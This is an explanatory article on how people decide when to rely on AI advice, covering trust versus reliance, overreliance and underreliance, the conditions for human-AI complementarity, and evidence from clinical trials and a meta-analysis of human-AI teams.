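# Deciding when to trust an AI and when to step in: the skills involved and the evidence on human-AI teams

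## What trust, reliance and complementarity mean

People who work with artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide, case by case, whether to accept its output, check it, replace it with their own answer, or let the system finish the job alone. Researchers in human-AI decision-making study how well people make these choices and what helps them choose better. The field grew out of older work on pilots, ships' crews and plant operators who supervised automatic machinery. It inherited a vocabulary in which "trust" can mean a belief, an attitude, an intention or an act.

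A trial in kidney medicine shows why it is useful to keep these concepts separate. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave difficult written cases to 97 doctors, three quarters of them kidney specialists. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three. Forty-four doctors worked without AI. The other 53 answered first and could then revise their answers after seeing suggestions from GPT-5, a large language model (a program trained on a large amount of text to produce text).

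A doctor in the second group might write down one disease and then see GPT-5 suggest another. Either could be right, or both could be wrong, and the doctor has to decide without an answer key. Across all the cases, doctors without AI got 37.2% right, doctors with GPT-5 got 57.5%, and GPT-5 alone got 77.1%.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance an act

Trust is the expectation that an AI will be right or do the job. Reliance is acting on its output. A doctor who copies GPT-5's diagnosis relies on it, whether or not they trust it.

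In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review whose definitions later authors still use, Lee and See wrote that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". Beliefs about a machine shape trust, which is an attitude towards it. Trust then shapes the intention to use the machine, but that intention leads to behaviour only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust the automation and intend to switch it on, yet have no time to do so, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

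People can also rely on what they do not trust. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students in computer science who thought highly of their teaching assistants but avoided asking them for help because they feared looking incompetent. They expected AI to make things up but used it often. One called it terrible at maths but the only option at two in the morning. Eight self-reports cannot show how common this is, but they do show that it happens, and that a more accurate or better explained AI need not change how much people rely on it.

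Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what a system can do. Trust above that level is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. In a narrower statistical sense, a person or an AI is calibrated when their stated confidence matches how often they are right. For example, the answers they give with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

### Relying too much and too little

How much a person should rely on an AI depends on how often it is right, so overreliance and underreliance have to be judged case by case. Overreliance means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong and the person could have done better. Underreliance means rejecting its output when it is right and the person is wrong. To identify them, an experimenter needs to know the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the person's final answer in each case. When either the person or the AI starts out right and the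 other wrong, the person can end up with either answer, which gives four possible outcomes.

| Person's first answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance on oneself |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |

Reliance is harder to score when the person and the AI both start out right or both start out wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found two main ways of handling these cases. The older method counts people as relying appropriately if they were right, were shown correct advice and kept their answer, though they may not have read the advice. It counts them as overrelying if they were wrong, were shown wrong advice and stayed wrong, though they may have had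 no better answer. The newer method, used in ten of the 22 experiments, excludes these cases. It measures only how often people switched to the AI's answer when they should have and how often they kept their own when they should have.

In the kidney trial, GPT-5 was right and the doctor was at first wrong on 178 answers. The doctors corrected 85 of these (47.8%), and the other 93 are cases of underreliance. There was little sign of overreliance, as only one of 69 initially right answers turned wrong after a wrong suggestion. But this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 69 seem to be nearly all the right first answers in the group, about a quarter of the total, and GPT-5 could mislead a doctor only on the cases it got wrong.

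Agreement with a wrong AI also does not prove that the AI caused the mistake. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not see it. The difference was not statistically significant. Much of what looks like obedience here may be error overlap, the extent to which a person and an AI make mistakes on the same cases.

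### Augmentation and complementarity

The doctors in the kidney trial did better with GPT-5 than without it. That is augmentation: the person with the AI beats the person alone. Complementarity is a stiffer standard, under which the person and the AI together beat the better of the two alone. Some authors call this synergy. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the condition as an inequality:

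error of the team < min(error of the person, error of the AI)

In the kidney trial, the team's error was 42.5%, compared with 62.8% for unaided doctors and 22.9% for GPT-5 alone. The team did better than the doctors but worse than GPT-5, so the trial shows augmentation without complementarity. Leaving the doctors out would have given the best score on these written cases. Bentegeac and colleagues do not draw that conclusion for hospitals, because real patients do not come with the tidy information around a single diagnosis that a written case supplies.

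Now suppose that nobody had tested GPT-5 alone. We would know that the doctors' score rose from 37.2% to 57.5% with its help, but not whether the team had achieved complementarity. It would have done so if GPT-5 alone scored 45%, but if GPT-5 alone scored 77%, the doctors made the result worse. A study that compares only "person" with "person plus AI" can't establish complementarity, however large the gain, because the inequality also requires the AI's score alone. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, observe that studies often stop at this comparison, and that when researchers do test the AI alone, it usually beats the team.

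A trial of treatment decisions shows how much the AI's score on its own can matter. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians worked through cases with or without GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, and those who had it scored higher. But *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025) reports that the physicians with GPT-4 did no better than GPT-4 by itself. The headline result of Cusacovich and colleagues, a rise from 62.3% to 74.6% correct, also compares only performance with and without AI. Taken alone, it is evidence of augmentation but leaves open whether there was complementarity.

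Augmentation can also fail to occur. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) found no significant gain when physicians had access to GPT-4 for diagnosis. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), the median scores were 76% for physicians with GPT-4, 74% for physicians without it and 92% for GPT-4 alone.

The measured size of an augmentation depends on the baseline. In the kidney trial, doctors who were about to see GPT-5's suggestions scored only 25.4% on their first attempts. The gain is 32 points when measured from those attempts, but 20 points when measured from the scores of a separate group who worked alone. The smaller figure is safer, since people who know that help is coming may not try as hard the first time.

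Ferrario and colleagues point out three limits of complementarity. It can be established only afterwards, once the right answers are known, so a doctor cannot use it to decide what to do in the middle of a case. It is also relative, so two poor diagnosticians achieve it if they do slightly better together than either does alone, even if their joint performance is still poor. Finally, it ignores the resources a team uses, so a team that spends an extra hour per case to gain half a point still achieves it.

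### From autopilots to algorithms

Concern about relying on automation too much or too little is older than modern AI. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley sorted people's interactions with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use is the operator's own choice to switch a system on or off. Misuse is overreliance, as when an operator stops monitoring. Disuse is neglect of the system, commonly caused by false alarms that occur because designers forget how rare the event they want to detect is. Suppose a fault occurs in one hour out of a thousand, and an alarm catches 99% of faults but also goes off in 1% of normal hours. Operators will hear about ten false alarms for every true one, and will soon start ignoring them. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a task without considering how it affects the operators.

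Lee and See give examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the plane. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, refused to use automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See therefore asked designers to aim for appropriate reliance rather than more trust, which would have made the first two cases worse.

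Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, studied a more common situation, in which a statistical model makes mistakes but fewer than people do. In most of their five studies, participants forecast how well business students had done from the students' application files, with bonus money for accuracy. Before choosing whose forecasts would decide the bonus, some participants saw the model's results over 15 practice cases, some saw their own, some saw both and some saw neither. The model outperformed people in every study. In a second task, ranking American states by number of airline passengers, people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Yet participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose its forecasts than those who had not. This was true even of people who had seen the model outperform the human forecaster, though the difference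 was not significant in one of the four studies that allowed this comparison. Seeing the model make small mistakes reduced people's confidence in it, while seeing larger human mistakes mostly did not reduce their confidence in the human forecaster.

"Algorithm aversion" soon came to mean a general dislike of algorithms, which is not what Dietvorst and colleagues had found. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out that participants in the control groups, who had not seen the model err, chose it more often than they chose the human. In one of their own experiments 202 people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, received advice of 163 pounds (the truth was 164) and guessed again. Some believed that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Logg and colleagues measured how far each person moved:

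weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

On average, people moved 45% of the way toward advice from an algorithm and 30% of the way toward advice from other people. Someone who first guessed 183 pounds and was advised 163 would come down to 174 if the advice came from an algorithm and 177 if it came from people. When Logg and colleagues asked other researchers to predict the outcome of a similar experiment, they expected people to give more weight to human advice. Professional forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

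The two findings are largely compatible. Dietvorst's participants avoided a model after seeing it fail, and most of them were comparing it with themselves. Logg's participants had seen no failures and were comparing the algorithm with other people. When Logg and colleagues made participants choose between the algorithm and their own estimate, the preference for the algorithm weakened. The weight of 0.45 was also too low. The best policy with advice from one random stranger is roughly to split the difference, a weight of 0.5, and this advice pooled the guesses of 415 people, so it should have received more weight. People can therefore prefer an algorithm's advice to other people's and still rely on it too little.

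### The trouble with measuring trust

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, doubt that trust should be central to this research. Calibrated trust and appropriate reliance differ in theory, but they argue that experimenters measure both in largely the same way, by making the AI better or worse and counting how often users follow it. That would make "calibrated trust" another name for reliance.

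Questionnaires remain common, however. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of explainable AI, criticizes much research for still measuring trust by a single overall self-report. Their continued use does not make the concept sound, because one rating cannot match performance that varies from case to case. A rating may also fail to predict use, since the students whom Pal and colleagues interviewed would presumably have rated AI low and kept using it.

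Raees and Papangelis had made the case for reliance some months earlier. Reliance is behaviour, so experimenters can observe it, score it against the right answer and test whether a change of procedure improves it. They add that counting how often people agree with the AI is not enough. A person who accepts every answer from an AI that is right nine times in ten scores well without exercising any judgment. Their approach seems sufficient for measuring what people do with advice, but the evidence behind it is narrow, since 20 of their 22 experiments used novices, often on tasks far from the participants' own work.

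Benk and Sokol's other complaint, that any score for reliance needs a known right answer, is harder to address. They imagine an app that sends a hiker down the shorter of two paths. The app is correct about the distance, but the path has no shelter, a storm breaks, and the hiker slips and injures their head. The app's accuracy doesn't settle whether the hiker relied on it appropriately, because that depends on what the decision was about. Benk and Sokol accept that the usual measures work for well-defined problems, and a written case with one diagnosis is such a problem. Treatment decisions are less well defined. For the trial with 92 physicians, experts first had to agree on scoring rubrics to use in place of an answer key. Measuring complementarity also requires an answer key, so the figures mean less when the key is more disputable.

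### The decisions a user faces

The practical choices come in roughly this order.

1. Whether to combine at all. If the AI alone, or the person alone, does better than the pair, adding the other costs time and accuracy.
2. How far to believe the AI, and how far to believe oneself. Both judgments need a track record, and people build one from outcome feedback, which means learning after a decision what the right answer was.
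3. Whether to check. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without looking for evidence against it, leads people to skip this. One remedy is cognitive forcing, a step that makes people think before they can accept the advice, such as recording their own answer first.
4. Whose answer to take when the two disagree. Replacing the AI's answer with one's own is an override.
5. How to divide the work. An organisation can adopt a deferral rule, which sends each case either to the AI or to a person.
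6. When to interrupt. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools, with little human input on the way. Its supervisor often has no single answer to accept or reject, only work in progress and the power to stop it.

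## Working out what a person and an AI can gain together

Before combining a person with an AI, it is worth finding out how much they could gain from working together. Their accuracy figures alone are not enough to determine this. A person who is right 75% of the time and an AI that is right 85% of the time could gain a lot or nothing, depending on whether they fail on the same cases.

### The four-way count

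The method needs a set of past cases with known answers. For each case, someone records the AI's answer and the answer the person gave before seeing it. Every case then falls into one of four groups. Here are invented figures for 1,000 cases:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 680 | 70 |
| Person wrong | 170 | 80 |

The person is right in 750 cases (75%) and the AI in 850 (85%). At least one of them is right in 920 cases, so a method that only chooses between their two answers can score at most 92%, by picking a right answer whenever there is one.

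The AI gets 150 cases wrong, and the person has the right answer to 70 of them. Those 70 are the most that the person can add by choosing well. That number depends on how much the two sets of errors overlap, and it can change even if both accuracy figures stay the same. If the person's errors were independent of the AI's, the person would be right on three quarters of the AI's errors, or about 112 cases, and the ceiling would be 96%. If the person missed every case that the AI missed, the person could add nothing and the ceiling would be 85%.

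Hemmer and colleagues trace these differences to two sources, information and capability. A radiologist may have talked to the patient, while the AI has only the scan. The two can also process the same scan differently. An organisation that cannot name anything its staff know or do better than the AI should expect few cases in which only the person is right.

The count needs more than 100 cases, because a trial run of that size would contain about seven in which only the person is right, too few to learn how well the person handles them.

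### The break-even condition

Nobody picks the better answer every time. Let *a* be the share of "only the AI right" cases in which the person takes the AI's answer, and *b* the share of "only the person right" cases in which the person keeps their own. Assume for now that when both give the same answer, that answer stands. Then

correct answers by the team = 680 + 170*a* + 70*b*

The AI alone gets 680 + 170, so the team beats it only if

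70*b* > 170(1 − *a*)

On the left are the AI's mistakes that the person corrects. On the right are the AI's correct answers that the person throws away.

Suppose *a* is 0.7 and *b* is 0.5. The person corrects 35 mistakes but throws away 51 correct answers, so the team scores 83.4%, which is worse than the AI scores alone. If *a* rises to 0.9 and *b* stays at 0.5, the person throws away only 17 correct answers and the team scores 86.8%. The score rises because the person overrules the AI less often when it is right, even though they are no better at catching its mistakes.

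The condition can also be written as a ratio:

*b* / (1 − *a*) > 170 / 70, or about 2.4

In other words, the person must be at least 2.4 times as likely to stick to their own answer when it is right as when the AI's answer is right. Someone who cannot tell these situations apart sticks to their own answer equally often in both, so their ratio is 1. They will score between 75% and 85%, depending on how often they follow the AI. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) prove more generally, in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, that for yes-or-no decisions, a person with no ability to tell good advice from bad is not expected to beat any AI that does better than chance.

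*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves the break-even condition in general form. If the AI is more accurate and the team keeps every answer on which the two agree, the team achieves complementarity exactly when the person's overrides correct more errors than they introduce. If the person is more accurate, the condition is that switching to the AI's answer helps more often than it hurts.

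### What happens as the AI improves

Now give the same person a stronger AI:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 730 | 20 |
| Person wrong | 220 | 30 |

The person still scores 75%, but the AI now scores 95%, and perfect choice between them would score 97%. With *a* at 0.9, even a person who never gives up a correct answer (*b* = 1) brings the team to only 94.8%. In 1,000 cases, they correct all 20 of the AI mistakes they can correct but reject 22 of the AI's correct answers. The ratio the person has to reach is now 220/20, or 11.

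This is partly due to the particular figures, because a better AI could have been better on different cases. But even if the person happened to be right on all 50 of the AI's errors, the most favourable arrangement possible, they would still need a ratio of 5, about twice what the weaker AI required. Schoeffer and colleagues, using a different method, also find that the requirement gets stricter as the AI gets more accurate. In yes-or-no decisions, a team can beat an AI that is 70% accurate only if the person follows more than 40% of its answers. The figure is 80% for an AI that is 90% accurate and 90% for one that is 95% accurate.

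As AI improves, a person has to overrule it less often and with better reason. When this person and the stronger AI disagree and one of them is right, the AI is right eleven times out of twelve. Overriding the AI helps only if the person has evidence strong enough to reverse those odds, such as a fact the AI did not have. An ordinary feeling of being right is not enough, because the person presumably also had it in the eleven cases where the AI was right.

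The person still improves with the AI's help, from 75% to 94.8%. This is again augmentation without complementarity, which will become more common if AI systems keep improving and their users do not. An organisation that cares only about accuracy on such cases may be right to let the AI answer alone.

### Measuring the two shares

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) named *a* "relative AI reliance" and *b* "relative self-reliance" in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, and researchers now usually use those terms. Calculating either measure requires a record of the person's first answer.

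In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, saw an AI's verdict and could then change their minds. The researchers picked the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them. Participants who saw only the verdict had an *a* of 30% and a *b* of 72%. Those who also saw which words had influenced the AI had an *a* of 39% and a *b* of 69%.

Participants who saw only the AI's verdict seem to have barely distinguished right advice from wrong. They switched to the AI's answer in 30% of the cases where switching was right and in 28% of the cases where it was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues take the other 72%, where participants kept a correct answer, as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but these participants usually kept their own answer whether the advice was right or wrong. Those who also saw highlighted words did slightly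 better, with figures of 39% and 31%. Neither group achieved complementarity.

*b* is not always high. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong advice only 40% of the time, and 38% of the time when the advice came with explanations. The kidney doctors in the previous section had an *a* of 48%.

A design change can also move the two shares in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that explanations containing examples raised *a* compared with explanations that pointed to features of the case, but lowered *b* compared with no explanation. Whether such a trade raises the score depends on the four-way count. In the first example above, one point of *a* is worth 2.4 points of *b*, and with the stronger AI it is worth 11. A designer who cares only about the score will therefore accept a larger loss of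 *b* for a smaller gain in *a*, until, in the extreme case, the person just copies the AI.

The best evidence on what trained professionals do comes from Campagner and colleagues, who collected data from seven clinical studies. In all of them clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's and then decided. The published counts allow *a* and *b* to be worked out:

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | *a* | *b* |
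|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 91% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 86% |
| Gut bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 85% |
| Bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 85% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 78% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 64% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 90% |

The team did better than either the clinicians or the AI alone in the last three studies, where the AI was slightly less accurate than the clinicians. In the first four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and the team did worse than the AI alone.

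Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI makes people less willing to correct it. Their own counts do not fit that explanation. In the four failures, the clinicians kept 85% to 91% of their correct answers, so they were still often correcting the AI, but they rarely took its answer when it was right and they were wrong. On the knee scans, they kept their own diagnosis 91% of the time when it was correct and 84% of the time when the AI's was. These teams did worse than the AI because they relied on it too little, and advice to be more sceptical would have made their results worse. However, all four studies used a simulated AI, and clinicians may respond differently to a tool they have worked with.

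### The ideal decision-maker

Counting the two types of error can mislead. With the first AI, if *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.2, the team scores 84.7%. The person accepts a wrong answer from the AI 56 times and rejects a right one 17 times, so the main fault seems to be relying on the AI too much. But the person also seems to rely on it too little, because always following it would raise the score to 85%.

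Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, untangle this by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker. This imaginary person sees the case, the human's first answer and the AI's answer, and makes the best possible use of them. Two scores mark out the range:

- The baseline is the score from always following whichever party is better overall. In the first example it is 85%.
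- The benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's expected score. It cannot exceed 92%, and will be lower if some of the AI's errors leave no visible sign.

The difference between the two is the most that combining the person and the AI can add. Guo and colleagues then divide a real person's shortfall from the benchmark into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong cases.

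For example, the person with *a* at 0.7 and *b* at 0.5 scored 83.4%, against a benchmark set at 92% for simplicity. The person and the AI disagree in 240 cases where one of them is right. The person sides with the AI in 119 + 35 = 154 of these, while the ideal decision-maker would do so in 170. An ideal decision-maker limited to siding with the AI 154 times would do so only when the AI is right, and would score 90.4%. The reliance loss is therefore 1.6 points (92 − 90.4) and the discrimination loss is 7 points (90.4 − 83.4). Most of this person's loss comes from difficulty telling when to trust the AI, rather than from how much they trust it overall.

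Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when they re-analysed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI of similar ability. The teams had achieved complementarity but captured only a small part of the possible gain. Participants followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, as the original researchers had suspected, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker gained almost nothing from their answers. That study had little chance of finding complementarity however well participants used the AI, and the researchers could have discovered this beforehand with a four-way count.

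These estimates are imperfect because, when every case is unique, nobody can calculate how well an ideal decision-maker would have done without hindsight. In their main analyses, Guo and colleagues in effect give the ideal decision-maker that hindsight, which inflates the discrimination loss by including some mistakes that nobody could have avoided. They also repeated the calculation with similar cases grouped together, which can understate the loss, and reached the same conclusions.

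### What the count leaves out

A correct answer can still be reached in some of the 80 cases in which both parties are wrong, which have so far been counted as lost. Hemmer and colleagues imagine a radiologist who suspects a malignant tumour and an AI that finds no cancer. If the radiologist learns which region of the image the AI relied on and combines this with the patient's history, the radiologist may correctly diagnose a benign tumour, which neither had proposed. Hemmer and colleagues therefore separate the gain from choosing between the two existing answers from the gain from finding a new one. In the first example, the AI makes 150 errors. Choosing well could fix 70 of them, and only a new answer could fix the other 80.

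Discussion can also introduce errors. In a 25-case illustration by Hemmer and colleagues, the team solves three cases that the person and the AI each got wrong alone, but gets two wrong that the AI alone would have got right.

In the ulcerative colitis study, the clinician and the AI were both wrong at first in 234 cases, and the clinician ended up right in 52 of them. In 15 other cases, both were right at first and the clinician switched to a wrong answer. This net gain of 37 correct answers makes up more than half of the team's small advantage over unaided clinicians. The AI may not be responsible for all of these changes, because the clinicians also got a second look at each case, and that alone may have changed some minds.

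When the answer is a number, a team can beat both parties without any discussion, by averaging their estimates. If a person values a house at $400,000, an AI values it at $460,000 and it sells for $425,000, the average is off by $5,000, while the individual estimates are off by $25,000 and $35,000. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, uses the difference between averaging and choosing to argue that a team should have to beat the better of the two answers in each case, not just the better party overall. In the first example, the team would have to exceed 92%, not 85%. A team can sometimes meet this standard by averaging numerical estimates, but never by choosing between two answers. The standard is useful for identifying teams that produce something new, but it is a poor guide to whether a team is worth having. A team that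 scored 91% would fail it, despite making 60 fewer errors per 1,000 cases than the AI.

The count also gives every error equal weight, but a missed cancer can be worse than a false alarm. It leaves out time as well. An AI may answer in seconds a question that takes a person ten minutes, but a team that needs the person's own answer first can't be faster than the person.

### What theory rules out

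The person and the AI can't safely avoid this counting by going with whoever is surer. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that no rule based on confidence is safe, even when both are perfectly calibrated.

An invented set of 100 yes-or-no cases illustrates the problem:

| Person's confidence | AI's confidence | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
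| 80% | 80% | 40 | They agree and are right |
| 60% | 60% | 40 | They agree and are right in 20 |
| 80% | 60% | 10 | They disagree and the AI is right |
| 60% | 80% | 10 | They disagree and the person is right |

A person and an AI can both be calibrated and still do worse by going with whoever is more confident than either would alone. In one example, the person is 80% confident in 50 cases and right in 40 of them, and 60% confident in another 50 and right in 30. The same is true of the AI, so each is right 70% of the time. But whenever they disagree, the more confident one is wrong, so going with that one's answer gives only 60% accuracy. This is possible because calibration describes accuracy across all the cases in which someone is 80% sure, and accuracy may be different in the cases where the other party disagrees.

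The theorem covers every fixed rule that turns the parties' probabilities into a yes or a no, including averaging, majority voting and routing cases by confidence. Any such rule either relies on the same party essentially every time or will, in some situation, do worse than the least accurate party. The exception is a rule that lets one party decide and has the other step in only when completely certain; being 95% sure is not enough. This is safe because a calibrated party that is completely certain is always right. Peng and colleagues suggest using this approach in practice, with a person or an AI stepping in only to catch obvious mistakes.

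This result covers the worst case, so it does not show that confidence rules usually fail. A doctor who is with the patient also has more information than two probabilities. Peng and colleagues identify two ways to avoid the worst case. One is independence between the person and the AI, which nobody can guarantee, and the other is data on how the two behave jointly. In the table above, anyone with such data would follow the less confident party in every disagreement and score 80%. The four-way count is a simple form of this data, and a better record would include each party's confidence.

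Error correlation measures how much two parties' mistakes overlap. It is 0 when the mistakes are unrelated and, for equally accurate parties, 1 when they always coincide. In the first example it is about 0.27. In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026; a different Guo and Wu from those above) state that above a certain error correlation, no way of combining answers and confidence can achieve complementarity. They reason that when errors are highly correlated, both parties are guessing in most of the remaining disagreements. They assume yes-or-no questions, evidence that follows a bell curve and confidence that is not badly miscalibrated. Their result does not cover discussion that produces new answers.

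The general idea is sound, but the threshold should not be used for planning. The formula applies only to parties who do little better than chance, for whom the threshold roughly equals their accuracy. Guo, Wu and Yiu apply it to parties who are 80% accurate and get a threshold of 0.8, but their full formula gives 3.2, and no correlation can exceed 1. They also say that nearly perfect parties need a correlation near zero, which contradicts a threshold that rises with accuracy.

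There is also reason to doubt that a sharp cut-off exists. If two equally accurate parties have normally distributed evidence that is less than perfectly correlated, the standard calculation shows that pooling it always helps, but the gain shrinks as the correlation grows.

Their test on data fits this milder reading. They used a formula to combine answers from people and image classifiers, without any collaboration between them. Pairs below the threshold gained 4.2 percentage points over the better party, while pairs above it gained 0.3, which was indistinguishable from zero. (They report 4,000 pairs, but 145 people and 20 classifiers make only 2,900 distinct pairs, so the figures need clarification.) Two parties who learned from the same material and look at the same evidence should expect to gain little by pooling their answers. They also risk counting that evidence twice when they agree.

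### Whether complementarity is the right target

Under the usual definition, a team achieves complementarity only if it outperforms the AI, so one case in 1,000 can decide the result. Ferrario and colleagues object to making this yes-or-no verdict the goal of design, partly because it comes late and ignores cost. An overall gain can also hide a loss for some group of patients. And if an AI makes no errors on a task, complementarity is impossible, even though a person who simply accepts its answers is using it well.

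Ferrario and colleagues propose keeping complementarity, but only as one piece of evidence. A patient or manager deciding whether to accept a team's answer wants to know whether the process behind it is reliable. A record of outperforming both the person and the AI working alone is evidence that it is, especially if the gain is large and has lasted. So are proper validation, trained staff and monitoring after deployment. Ferrario and colleagues therefore advise regulators not to make complementarity a legal requirement.

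For the problem of cost they suggest a calculation:

net gain = reduction in error − λ × cost

Here λ is the smallest improvement an institution demands per unit of cost. Complementarity is "efficient" if the net gain is positive.

In the first example, with *a* at 0.9 and *b* at 0.5, the team makes 18 fewer errors per 1,000 cases than the AI alone. The person has to answer all 1,000 cases to find the ones where they disagree with the AI. If each case takes them two minutes, they spend 2,000 minutes to avoid 18 errors, or nearly two hours per error. A hospital might find that worthwhile to avoid missing a tumour, but a company sorting customer emails would not.

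The calculation makes the trade-off explicit, but two institutions with identical data can still reach opposite conclusions if they choose different values of λ. Ferrario and colleagues accept that a claim of efficiency means little unless the value is published and defended. Their fix also only partly solves the problem of timing. A past record justifies relying on a team only while the team stays the same, and an update to the AI can suddenly change all four numbers in the count.

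## What human-AI teams have achieved in experiments

On average across several hundred experiments, people did better with an AI than without one, but the team did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It included only experiments that reported scores for the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Many had several versions or used several measures, so the 106 experiments yielded 370 comparisons.

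### Reading an effect size

Some of these experiments counted correct answers, others measured forecasting errors and others rated quality. To put the results on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each into an effect size called Hedges' *g*:

*g* = (team's average score − comparison's average score) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average. The full formula also includes a small correction for experiments with few participants. Suppose people working alone average 60 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 10. If people with AI average 64, *g* is 0.4. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. A negative *g* means the team did worse.

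A drawback of *g* is that it does not correspond to a fixed number of extra correct answers. The same four points would give a *g* of 0.8 if scores were half as spread out.

### The average, and what it hides

The main results of the 2024 meta-analysis were:

| Comparison | Average *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better party | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
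| Same, when the task was deciding | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Same, when the task was creating | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Same, when the person was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Same, when the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The first two rows show augmentation without complementarity, at least on the measures the researchers chose.

That average is a poor guide to any single case. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that nearly 98% of the variation in how teams performed against the better party comes from real differences between studies rather than chance. The lower rows of the table show two of those differences.

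Deciding means choosing from a fixed set of options. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), the university's announcement of the findings, gives diagnosing patients and spotting deepfakes as examples. Creating means producing something open-ended, such as a picture or a summary of social media posts. Only 34 of the comparisons involved creating, and their average gain could be due to chance, though the difference between creating and deciding is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work divides naturally between a person and an AI because some parts need human insight and others are routine. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each produced a complete answer, and the person made the final choice. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned them separate parts of the task in advance, too few to test this explanation.

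The difference between teams where the human was better alone and teams where the AI was better alone is larger and more certain. One group of researchers used the same design for several tasks. When people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, they scored 55% alone, the AI scored 73% alone, and the two together scored 69%. When people identified birds in photographs, they scored 81% alone, the AI scored 73% alone, and the two together scored 90%.

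Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI's answer. This is plausible, since someone who scores 55% on two-choice questions is doing little better than guessing and has little basis for overruling anyone. But the way the comparison is set up may also explain part of the pattern. The person had the final say in more than 95% of the systems. When the person was better alone, the team could do better still if the AI's advice helped that person. When the AI was better alone, the team could beat it only if the results improved when a weaker decision-maker overruled it, which is much harder. The seven clinical studies in the previous section show the same split.

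Explaining the AI's answer to people and showing them its confidence are both popular design features, but neither made a significant difference to how teams performed compared with the better of the human or the AI alone.

### Newer AI, same pattern

The AI systems in these experiments are old. The search for studies ended in June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release, and most of the systems were classifiers and forecasting models built for one task. Unlike language models, they could not discuss a case or write out their reasons.

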